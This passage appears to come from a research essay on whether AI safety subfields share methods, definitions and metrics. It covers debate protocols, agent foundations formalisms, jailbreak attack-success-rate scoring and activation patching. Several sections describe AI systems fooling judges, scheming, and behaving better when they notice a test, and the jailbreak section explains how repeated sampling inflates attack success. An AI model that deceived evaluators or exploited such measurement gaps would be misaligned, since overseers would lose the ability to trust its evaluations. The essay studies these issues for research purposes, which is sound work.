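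A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also in 2026, was less encouraging. The solver improved, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the easier problems in that experiment, on which the starting model already did very well. But they had the same trouble before they limited their own critic to 150 words, when it won almost every debate by writing at length. The word limit may matter as much as the difficulty of the problems, and an experiment that changed only one of the two could show which explanation is right.

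Training may also explain part of the disagreement about rebuttals. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and allowing it fewer than 50 words, training worked better if the solver could reply to the critic. They did not see this advantage with the normal judge.

### Attempts at a common measure

Researchers who ran the same debates could still disagree about the outcome because they use different metrics. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. Kenton and colleagues now use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge is always right and 0 if its verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

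Suppose a model gives 80 correct answers and 20 incorrect ones. One judge accepts them all. A second, more careful judge accepts 60 of the correct answers and 4 of the incorrect ones.

| Metric | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.46 |

The judge who never rejects anything scores better than the careful one on accuracy but worse on the other two metrics. If papers published four counts (correct answers accepted and rejected, and incorrect answers accepted and rejected), readers could calculate all three metrics.

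Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that, instead of judge accuracy, the field should measure whether a training method rewards a model more for telling the truth than for lying. Judge accuracy does not always show this. They imagine a protocol in which the judge believes whatever answer the AI chooses. With today's mostly truthful models, the judge would be very accurate despite providing no supervision.

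Their alternative is the agent score difference:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when the AI argues for it, and p(false) is the same for the false answer. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their logs is log(0.8 / 0.6), or about 0.29, so the AI does better by telling the truth. If the judge gives a probability of 0.8 to whichever answer the AI argues for, the difference is zero and the AI gains nothing from honesty.

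The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. They do add up to 1 in a simultaneous debate between identical models, because the judge reads the same arguments whichever side each debater takes. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8, the false answer gets 0.2 and the agent score difference is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. In this case, the metric carries the same information as the judge's probability for the true answer. Its main advantage is that it also works for consultancy and other protocols, so researchers can compare protocols without deciding how often a consultant would lie.

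In a small demonstration with 100 school mathematics questions and one judge model, debate scored higher than every other protocol. Consultancy scored lower than having the judge ignore the AI. The demonstration used the Brier score instead of a logarithmic score, because the logarithm becomes infinite if the judge gives an answer a probability of zero.

Nobody else appears to have adopted the agent score difference. Carro and colleagues cite the 2025 paper only for its use of a calculator, and report accuracy instead. A lack of suitable data does not explain this. Both Kenton and colleagues in 2024 and Carro and colleagues ran consultancies for the true and the false answer to each question, and Carro and colleagues also recorded the judges' confidence. Researchers could estimate agent score differences from such data if they were willing to treat confidence ratings as probabilities. The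 metric is less suited to experiments in which the AI writes its own solution, because there may be no obvious false answer to assign.

### Sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments

Other oversight experiments have similar aims but use different comparisons. In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts get help from a model that knows more than they do but less than experts. The experiment tests whether this help lets the non-experts match the experts. Bowman and colleagues formalized this design in 2022, building on an earlier proposal by Cotra. Many debate experiments are simplified versions of it that replace the experts with an answer key and the non-experts with a weaker model.

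Weak-to-strong experiments remove the conversation altogether. A strong model learns from a weak model's imperfect labels, and researchers see how far it surpasses its teacher. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, credit Burns and colleagues' 2023 study of this approach with a metric called performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

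Debate and weak-to-strong experiments can both report the share of a performance gap that a method recovers, but their results are not comparable unless researchers define the gap's floor and ceiling the same way. In weak-to-strong experiments, the floor is the weak model's own performance and the ceiling is that of the strong model trained on correct labels. Kenton and colleagues used the same metric in 2026, but their floor was the accuracy of a solver trained without a critic. With a ceiling of 77.3 percent, the debate version recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or 45 percent of the gap. Using the judge's own accuracy of 66.7 percent as the floor, as in a weak-to-strong experiment, would have raised the figure to 76 percent.

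### Debate theory has a shared formalism

Theoretical work on debate is much more uniform. It comes from complexity theory, which studies what a verifier with limited resources can learn from powerful provers who may be lying. Debate theory treats the debaters as the provers and human judgment as an "oracle", a black box that answers yes or no to simple questions. A good protocol lets an honest debater win when the claim is true, and makes a dishonest one almost certain to lose when it is false. Theorists then ask how much work the debaters and the judge must do.

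Because they share these definitions, theorists can say what each new protocol adds. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the sequence. The 2018 protocol assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020, Barnes pointed out that a debater with limited power could make a false argument that an equally limited opponent could not efficiently refute. A later protocol worked for limited debaters but covered fewer problems. In 2025, another covered more problems, but its guarantee held only on average. The paper's new protocol covers the same problems as the 2025 one and guarantees that honesty is the best strategy for every question.

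The new protocol limits how fragile an argument can be. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and a debater, Alice, says two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. If her opponent, Bob, picks one of her supporting papers at random, his chance of finding a mistake is at least (1/6) / (2/3), or one in four.

If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. If her argument is stable, he picks a paper and the debate narrows to that paper. After several steps, the human judge has only one simple claim to check.

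If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, three levels of argument produce 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom. If Bob has a one-in-four chance at each level, he has a one-in-64 chance of reaching a mistake in a single debate, so repeating the debate a few hundred times would almost certainly expose Alice. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, so other theorists know which assumption they would have to change.

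The experiments do not implement these protocols, because their judges usually read a short exchange and decide the whole question instead of checking one small claim at the end of a long chain. Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that the theoretical guarantees apply only after training has settled, whereas their debaters had not been trained to debate. Their 2026 experiment included training, but the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. After finding a flaw in the solution, the judge might still have to solve the problem itself, which loses some of the theoretical advantage.

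Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind is an author of the new protocol and of both of Kenton and colleagues' studies, so theorists and experimenters are not isolated from each other. The gap between theory and experiment probably has more to do with the difficulty of the tasks. Few existing datasets divide a hard question into many levels of smaller claims, and people would have to judge those claims consistently. The theory also leaves out some of what makes real judgment hard. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same errors. For example, it would be a mistake to count 60 papers that rely on one flawed dataset as 60 independent pieces of evidence.

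### Exploration or lost comparability?

Much of the variety has been useful, because settling on one task and one metric in 2023 would have standardized some of the young subfield's mistakes. If everyone had kept using QuALITY, researchers might still mistake the value of quotations from a text the judge can't see for the value of argument. Comparing debate with direct answers showed how weak consultancy was as a baseline, and training debaters showed that they learn to exploit a judge in ways a single debate would not reveal.

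New experiments often change several things at once. Compared with Khan and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues used different tasks, different rules for choosing sides, a stronger baseline and another metric. They say that differences like these prevent them from fully reconciling their results with earlier ones. Some experiments do build on earlier work. Kenton and colleagues based many of their 2024 prompts on those of Khan and colleagues, and Elasky and colleagues extended code that Samuel Arnesen originally wrote. Reusing code and prompts saves time, but it does not make two results comparable if the task and scoring have changed.

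The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues offers a better compromise. Keeping QuALITY as one of nine tasks let them reproduce Khan and colleagues' result and then show where it stopped applying. Later teams could do the same by adding one public task from an earlier experiment and reporting how often the judge was right without help. This would take few extra resources for inference-only experiments, but more for training experiments. Outsiders cannot use Kenton and colleagues' 2026 task this way because the mathematics dataset is proprietary.

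## What do agent foundations and conceptual work share?

Few papers in agent foundations and conceptual work contain experiments, so counts of software, models and benchmarks are close to zero. A paper that proves a theorem about idealized agents has no model to load into TransformerLens or score on HarmBench. But theorists can share definitions, formal models, proof techniques and problems, as debate theorists do, so a fair measure has to include those.

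A program called FairBot is an example of this kind of sharing. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, describes programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once and can read each other's source code. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Barász and colleagues proved that two FairBots cooperate, even though each seems to need a proof about the other first.

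The proof that two FairBots cooperate uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove that a sentence is true if it is provable, the system can also prove the sentence itself. Here the sentence is "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of it exists, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes the sentence true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both FairBots cooperate. Critch later adapted the argument to programs that only search for proofs up to a fixed length. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of reasoning in Lean 4, a language for computer-verified proofs. Someone counting the software used in these works would find Lean in the last one and nothing in the others, although all of them use the same game and proof technique.

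### Three indicators for theory

A study of theoretical work could record three things about each pair of papers:

- Reuse of a definition: the later paper adopts the earlier one's definition unchanged.
- Dependence on a theorem: a proof in the later paper would fail if the earlier theorem were false.
- Work on the same open problem: both papers try to answer one stated question, perhaps by different methods.

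Whether a paper depends on a particular theorem is the hardest to establish, because someone has to read the proofs; a citation in the introduction is not enough evidence. The subfield has few enough conference papers to make this feasible, although including forum posts would add much more to read. Computer-verified proofs could eventually save much of the reading, since a Lean proof has to refer explicitly to every theorem it uses. Shared problems may also become easier to count. Levine's survey draws on a public repository that labels open problems with codes such as MAIS-01, and researchers could search for those codes if later papers include them.

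### What the main formalisms supply

Much of agent foundations starts from the same idealized agent, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) call this agent unrealistic but a useful first approximation, and point out that it underlies a huge amount of work in statistics, economics and computer science. Because it is so widely used, its presence in two subfields is weak evidence that they are converging, as is their shared use of PyTorch. The formalisms developed within agent foundations mostly address ways this agent fails.

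One failure is that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real reasoner does not know the billionth digit of π, even though the definition of π settles it. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in "the billionth digit is 7" pays one dollar if the statement is true, and a reasoner who has not calculated the digit might price it at ten cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists and that ten other desirable properties follow from this criterion. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, calls the work a partial solution.

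Later authors have more clearly taken up the problem than the theorem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, praises logical induction but notes that it sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of the computation required. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, develop a theory of choice for agents that are not logically omniscient. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) considers bets that no finite check can settle. One of its examples amounts to "there is a largest whole number", which is false but looks true if one checks only the numbers up to some limit.

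The standard agent also stands outside the world it reasons about. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant collect the problems that arise when an agent is part of its world and has to reason about itself. They describe logical induction, which Garrabrant helped develop, as "an early attempt". Their paper mainly supplies a vocabulary and a list of problems. For example, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues cite it for the concept of embedded agency but take their theorems from elsewhere.

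Causal influence diagrams let researchers read an agent's incentives from a drawing. Each diagram has nodes for chance events, decisions and utilities, with arrows from causes to effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) defines two concepts, observation incentives and intervention incentives. *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Everitt and colleagues, uses four concepts with different names and proves a graphical test for each. For instance, an agent can have an "instrumental control incentive" over something if arrows lead from its decision through that thing to its utility. The tests use no numbers, so they cannot show which of two incentives is stronger.

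Three later papers make different use of this work:

- *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) reuses the definition of a diagram to help language model agents consider the effects of a decision, such as whether to run a script.
- *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) draws on later versions of the diagrams to build a new framework.
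- *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) cites the incentive analysis but calls its own subject "different in kind", because it installs incentives in an agent instead of finding those already there.

A citation count would treat all three alike.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy, Appel and others have developed since 2020, deals with worlds too complicated for the agent to describe. The usual guarantees for Bayesian agents require the true world to be among the hypotheses they consider. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead hold a set of possibilities without assigning probabilities to them, and it rates each policy by its worst case:

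value of a policy = lowest expected return among the possibilities

Suppose one slot machine pays 50 cents on average, and another pays either 90 or 20 cents on average, depending on a setting that nobody can estimate. A Bayesian who considers the two settings equally likely values the second machine at 55 cents and chooses it. An infra-Bayesian values it at 20 cents and chooses the first.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for simple problems in which the environment has no changing state. An infra-Bayesian belief can contain infinitely many ways of evaluating a policy, which no computer could store. The design relies on Appel's earlier theorem that only certain "minimal points" affect the result, so the agent needs to store only the corners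 of the set they form. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) brings the approach closer to mainstream learning theory and cites work on robust decision processes and the statistical complexity of decision making.

### Reflective oracles, step by step

The work on reflective oracles is a short chain on which we can try all three indicators. Fallenstein and colleagues began it in 2015 with a puzzle about the game Matching Pennies. Two players choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match. If both players are programs that can predict each other perfectly, neither can settle on a choice, because one of them would always do better by switching.

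Fallenstein and colleagues' solution is an imaginary device, called an oracle, that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" M may also query the oracle, which can create paradoxes. For example, a program could query whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering that query with a coin toss, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an oracle exists and that agents who use it to choose their actions will play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

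*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) applied reflective oracles to a problem that Kalai and Lehrer raised in 1993. Bayesian players learn to predict one another if each starts by giving some probability to the strategies the others use. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses for a player who is unsure which strategies in the class the others are using. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one small class that works contains the strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the best response may fall outside the class. The paper used reflective oracles to build a class that contains the best responses and includes every computable strategy.

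They also proved that a computer can approximate a reflective oracle ever more closely, though with no way to tell how close the approximation is. The proof starts from the 2015 theorem that such an oracle exists.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) return to the same problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They import the approximation theorem and extend the oracle to programs with more than two possible outputs. They also say that the 2016 paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution" to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply a solution. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers, so they were correcting their own work. The correction is evidence of a shared standard for accepting a result, which is the top rung of the ladder of sharing.

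The definition of the oracle changed along the way. Consider a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. In both later versions, the oracle must say yes if p is below 0.3 and no if p is above 0.5. The versions differ in between:

| Version | Answer when p is between 0.3 and 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Fallenstein and colleagues, main definition | Not covered, because the program might never stop |
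| Leike and colleagues | Anything, including a random answer |
| Wyeth and colleagues | Yes below a single cut-off and no above it |

Any oracle that obeys the cut-off rule also satisfies the 2016 definition, but the reverse is not true. A theorem about one kind may therefore need a new proof for the other. Wyeth and colleagues devote an appendix to approximating oracles that obey the cut-off rule.

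Meulemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, study agents that predict their own actions as well as the world around them. They use the cut-off definition for programs with two outputs, quote the 2015 existence theorem and use a theorem from Wyeth and colleagues. They describe one of their main proofs as a "minor variation" on earlier ones.

| Later paper | Same definition? | Depends on an earlier theorem? | Same problem? |
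|---|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues | No | Yes | No, it moves from single games to learning over time |
| Wyeth and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Yes, for two outputs | Yes | Extended to agents that predict themselves |

Counting only unchanged definitions would miss the first two links, even though the proofs build directly on one another. A better rule would also count a changed definition if the paper explains how it relates to the old one, as Wyeth and colleagues do.

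I chose this chain of papers for its connections, so it cannot represent the whole subfield. Each paper also shares at least one author with the one before. The strongest sign that the method has spread is that most of Meulemans's team did not work on the earlier papers.

The teams also disagree about what makes a choice rational. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents follow causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes. Meulemans and colleagues' agents also treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a single prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, Fallenstein's agents defect, while Meulemans's can cooperate. Like Kuhn's chemists, the two teams can use the same tools without agreeing on the foundations.

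### Do conceptual terms keep their meaning?

Conceptual papers have no theorems to depend on, so a common vocabulary matters more. Much of it comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is itself a search for a good model, and if the resulting model is also an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer.

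Outer alignment means closing the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended, while inner alignment means closing the gap between the mesa-optimizer's own objective and the training objective. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If the doors are then blue, the agent might still look for doors, or it might go to anything red.

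Later papers often drop the condition that the model must be an optimizer. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, first describes inner alignment as whether a system robustly fulfils the objective it was given, and only then gives the 2019 definition. An image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them would have an inner alignment problem under the first description, but under the 2019 definition only if it carries out an internal search. *AI Deception* (2025), another survey, asks how to make a model pursue the intended objective instead of a correlated proxy when the reward is already perfect. This is closer to the 2019 definition, because a perfect reward leaves no gap between the intended objective and the training objective.

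The meaning of "deceptive alignment" has changed in a different way. For Hubinger and colleagues (2019), a deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer pursues the training objective only as a means to some other goal. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) applies the term to any system whose goals differ from its designers' intentions and which strategically acts aligned during evaluation or monitoring. If a company wants an AI system to inform readers but trains it to get clicks, the system may come to care only about clicks and behave better whenever it notices a test. That system is deceptively aligned by the 2025 definition, but by the 2019 definition it has an outer alignment problem, because its goal is the one it was trained on.

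The term "mesa-optimization" has moved furthest from its original use. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) uses it for the hypothesis that language models learn from their prompts by fitting a small temporary model to the sequence as they read it, then using that model to predict what comes next. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for certain kinds of data, training leads to a model that does this with one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem. This arguably meets the 2019 definition, but it has little to do with the original worry that a model might plan towards a goal nobody chose. A search for the term would therefore return papers on two largely separate subjects.

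Authors can change a term without causing confusion, as they did with "scheming". *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), by Balesni and colleagues, defines it as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals" and explains that this is broader than two earlier concepts, which concern behaviour during training. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on companies' internal use of AI, adopts nearly the same definition and credits its source, adding only that the system pretends to be aligned. Both papers count as reuse under the amended rule for definitions.

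### Shared forms of argument

Conceptual researchers also reuse forms of argument, such as threat models and safety cases. A threat model describes the steps by which a system could cause harm. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A developer can build a safety case by showing that one step in the threat model will not happen.

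Balesni and colleagues think the most worrying schemers would probably be able to reason without writing their thoughts down. If a model can reason only in text that people can read, its schemes should be much easier to detect. A developer could therefore base part of a safety case on the premise that its model can't reason without such text. Levine reports that newer models are increasingly able to do so, so anyone reusing the argument in 2026 would have to check the premise again.

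This suggests that a paper can depend on an argument much as it can depend on a theorem. A later paper depends on an earlier argument if its conclusion would have to change if one of the argument's premises turned out to be false. This test works only if authors state premises that could be false. *AI Behind Closed Doors* argues that a consistently scheming system would "by definition" be hard to detect. An evaluator who finds no scheming has then learned little, because successful scheming would look the same. But the report also points to less competent scheming that researchers have already observed in controlled settings.

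### One standard or several frameworks?

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) comes close to the view that these subfields lack agreed standards for progress. It objects that existing theoretical frameworks for alignment are tailored to particular toy scenarios, though it accepts that theorists do this to prove guarantees. If every framework has its own scenario, it is hard to tell whether a theorem in one is a bigger advance than a theorem in another. Garrabrant and colleagues did judge logical induction against an explicit list of requirements, but they wrote the list themselves.

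Levine's survey fits the opposite view, that a young theory should keep several frameworks, although he does not argue for it directly. He arranges the open problems by branch of mathematics and invites readers to add new research agendas. Meulemans and colleagues go further by developing a second kind of oracle alongside the reflective one. Reflective oracles let agents plan without a fixed horizon, but when a program never stops, they assign the missing probability arbitrarily. The new oracle avoids this but limits how often a program may consult it. If the field had already standardized on reflective oracles, researchers might not have noticed this trade-off.

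*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how separate the frameworks can be. It compares several ways to embed AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, in its environment. It praises the version that uses reflective oracles but doesn't cover an infra-Bayesian approach, which it considers a more extreme departure. Yet both approaches address the same problem, that an agent's hypotheses may not include the true world. Reflective oracles expand the set of hypotheses to include other agents of the same kind, while infra-Bayesians assume that no such set will be large enough and prepare for the worst case.

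I think there is a good case for keeping both while nobody knows which assumption will suit real AI systems. The case would be stronger if theorists tried rival frameworks on the same problems. Aryal and colleagues did this on a small scale with Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. An accurate predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expects the player to leave the second one. The researchers' infra-Bayesian agent learned to take only the closed box, which they count as optimal because it earns more. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes, since the choice cannot change what is already inside, and so could accept Newcomb's problem as a test but disagree about which agent had passed.

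## When papers name the same method, do they do the same thing?

Papers often use the same name for a method without following the same procedure. This nominal reuse distorts any count of method names. In the earlier worked example, 60 of subfield A's 100 papers used its most popular tool, 30 used another and 10 used a third. Suppose the most popular one is a method, activation patching, and the 60 papers split evenly among four incompatible versions of it. If each version counts separately, A's Herfindahl index falls from 0.46 to 0.19, and its effective number of methods rises from 2.2 to 5.3. Counting by name therefore made A look more than twice as concentrated as it was.

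Using the same name for different methods also inflates measured overlap. If half the papers in each of two subfields report an "attack success rate", the overlap in method names is at least 0.50. But if the subfields calculate that rate differently, their procedures may not overlap at all. When a name becomes fashionable, the overlap in names can rise for years without anyone adopting anyone else's procedure.

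Papers also use different names for the same method. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists four other names for activation patching: interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. A program that counted these separately would understate how many researchers use the technique. But merging them would also be a mistake, because researchers have used "causal tracing" both for a general form of patching and for a particular version that adds random noise to the input. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding that name.

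### Attack success rate

Safety evaluation papers often report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is usually the share of forbidden requests for which an attack works, not, as the name suggests, the share of attacks that work, and that researchers may try each request many times. The rate therefore depends on which requests researchers choose, which judge scores the responses, and how they combine several attempts into one verdict.

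The rule for combining attempts can matter more than the attack. The table shows how often a single request would count as a success under three rules, if the attempts are independent:

| Chance of success per attempt | One attempt | Any of ten succeeds | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | Almost never |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | Almost always | 35% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed two of these rules. A 2023 study reported a success rate of 89 percent for its new method and 31 percent for an established one. The researchers generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and judged only the most promising one, but they judged a single response from the established method. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison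 could not show that the new method was better.

Just repeating a request can produce a high attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the model Llama 2 7B Chat each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times, and their judge found at least one success for 83 percent of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods, the best method scored 88 percent on the same model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a study allowing many attempts should also report the success rate from repeating the unmodified request.

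A single-attempt rate cannot replace this check. One model might have a 2 percent chance of giving a forbidden response to any request, while another always gives one to 2 percent of requests and never to the rest. Both have a single-attempt rate of 2 percent. After 50 attempts per request, the expected share of requests with at least one forbidden response is 64 percent for the first model and still 2 percent for the second.

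The judge can make equally safe models look different even when the requests and number of attempts are the same. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have the same true rate of 50 percent, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each model's responses correctly. The judge's errors distort the measured rate just as a text extractor's errors distort a count of tools. The table shows the error rates implied by their figures.

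| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful responses caught | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless responses wrongly flagged | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

A judge's overall accuracy can hide differences in its error rates between models. To detect them, researchers would have to label a sample of responses from each model by hand, and could then use the same correction as for an extractor. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a harmless behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

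The requests may also fail to test what the researchers intend. The researchers who compared 17 methods wrote the 160 requests to violate AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten about political activities and judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety.

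### Changing only the scoring

Two later studies measured how much scoring choices affect results. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attack methods on five models and asked the judge for ten verdicts instead of one. When they counted only unanimous verdicts of "harmful", success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. Requiring unanimity did not lower the rates when they set the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, so they attribute the whole fall to inconsistent judging.

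The attack methods ranked in the same order, and Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that rankings are reliable even when the absolute figures are not. Their evidence is limited because they used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict could move a single run's result by ten points. Both judges also came from the same model family, which makes agreement more likely.

Rankings did change when *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used judges with different definitions of success. The paper tested eight attack methods on three small open-weight models with 50 requests and scored the results with three procedures. The last column shows the method on which the procedures disagreed most.

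| Scoring procedure | What counts as a success | Mean rate for all eight methods | Rate for the most disputed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | The response contains no listed refusal phrase | 68.3% | 96.0% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | The classifier gives it a risk score above 0.5 | 20.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | It is not a refusal and is specific and convincing enough to score above 0.5 | 26.8% | 2.7% |

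The most disputed method ranked first under keyword matching and the classifier but last under Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues read one model's 50 final responses to this method and found that 31 repeated the request instead of answering it. These responses contain no refusal, so keyword matching counts them as successes.

The three procedures differ in more than strictness. Another method scored zero with the classifier and 37.3 percent with Qwen3-30B. Calculations from the published results give a correlation of 0.77 between the keyword-matching and classifier rankings, but their correlations with the Qwen3-30B ranking are −0.46 and −0.55. With only eight methods, the negative values could be due to chance, but which attack appears most effective still depends on the procedure.

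Some of the disagreement may come from how the procedures handled multiple responses. Keyword matching counted a request as a success if any response passed, whereas the classifier scored one response chosen by a separate model. Nguyen and colleagues say that a fair comparison requires all judges to score the same saved responses. They did not repeat the whole experiment, do not claim that the differences are statistically significant, and had no independent check of Qwen3-30B's accuracy as a judge.

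They also reversed a ranking without changing the judge. On one model, one method initially led another 64 to 32 percent. After they limited both to five responses per request, the first method trailed 16 to 66 percent. The limit also reduced the number of separate searches the first method could make, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

### One label, several metrics

Attack success rate is not the only safety metric with this problem. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* catalogues 195 benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and records how each metric works as well as what it is called. Its author, Abiodun Solanke, identifies six families of metrics in which similar labels conceal different measurements:

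| Family | What the metrics measure or how they differ |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct moderation labels, correct short factual answers, or obedience to explicit rules |
| F1 | Detection of different things, with different categories and units |
| Safety score | Keeping forbidden information secret, safety for a particular user, or medical safety |
| Refusal and compliance | Refusing harmful requests, refusing safe ones, abstaining when unsure, or following professional ethics |
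| Attack success | Raw successes, distinct successful strategies, severity of harm, or the effect of a defence |
| Composite scores | Averages that weight every part equally, or whose weights depend on subject or difficulty |

A refusal rate of 95 percent is good if the requests are harmful and bad if they are harmless. Averaging refusal rates across papers without checking which kind of request each paper used would give a meaningless number.

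Solanke also describes the reverse problem, in which closely related measurements in one benchmark have different names. NESSiE measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, whether it gives out permitted information, and whether it does both. All three scores come from the same pairs of test cases and the same keyword matching, so counting them as three methods would exaggerate the variety.

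The catalogue shows that these collisions exist but not how common they are. Solanke did not use a program to count repeated labels or the different definitions behind them, and he lists this as a limitation. Because the catalogue has a separate entry for each metric's definition, someone could still count them.

The catalogue's "Popular" tier, which contains 7 of the 195 benchmarks, cannot fill this gap. Solanke put benchmarks in the tier if they were clearly community standards or had strong citation counts, and sorted the rest by complexity (68 high, 94 medium and 26 low). The seven were therefore chosen partly by reputation, and the other tiers don't measure popularity.

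Solanke sees signs that the field is beginning to consolidate, because the number of new benchmarks peaked at 57 in 2023 and fell by 18 percent in 2024. But Röttger and colleagues found more new safety datasets in 2024 than in 2023, so the decline may reflect which benchmarks Solanke's catalogue includes. Solanke also classifies 137 of the benchmarks' GitHub repositories as stale, so users may have to repair the code before it runs.

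### Activation patching

To find where a language model processes the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome, a researcher can run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace one component's activations with the saved ones, and check how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows which ones affect the answer.

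Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the result depends on which prompt the saved activations come from. If they come from an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure finds the components that track the language. Both experiments are activation patching, but they answer different questions.

The direction of the patch also matters. In "noising", researchers put activations from an altered prompt into a normal run and see what breaks the behaviour. In "denoising", they put normal activations into a run on the altered prompt and see what restores it. Suppose component C produces the right answer only if A and B both send it the right signal. Noising any of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds them all. Denoising A or B alone does nothing because the other is still wrong, so denoising finds only C. If the right signal from either A or B is enough, denoising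 finds all three and noising finds only C. Two teams could therefore patch the same model correctly, in opposite directions, and report different circuits.

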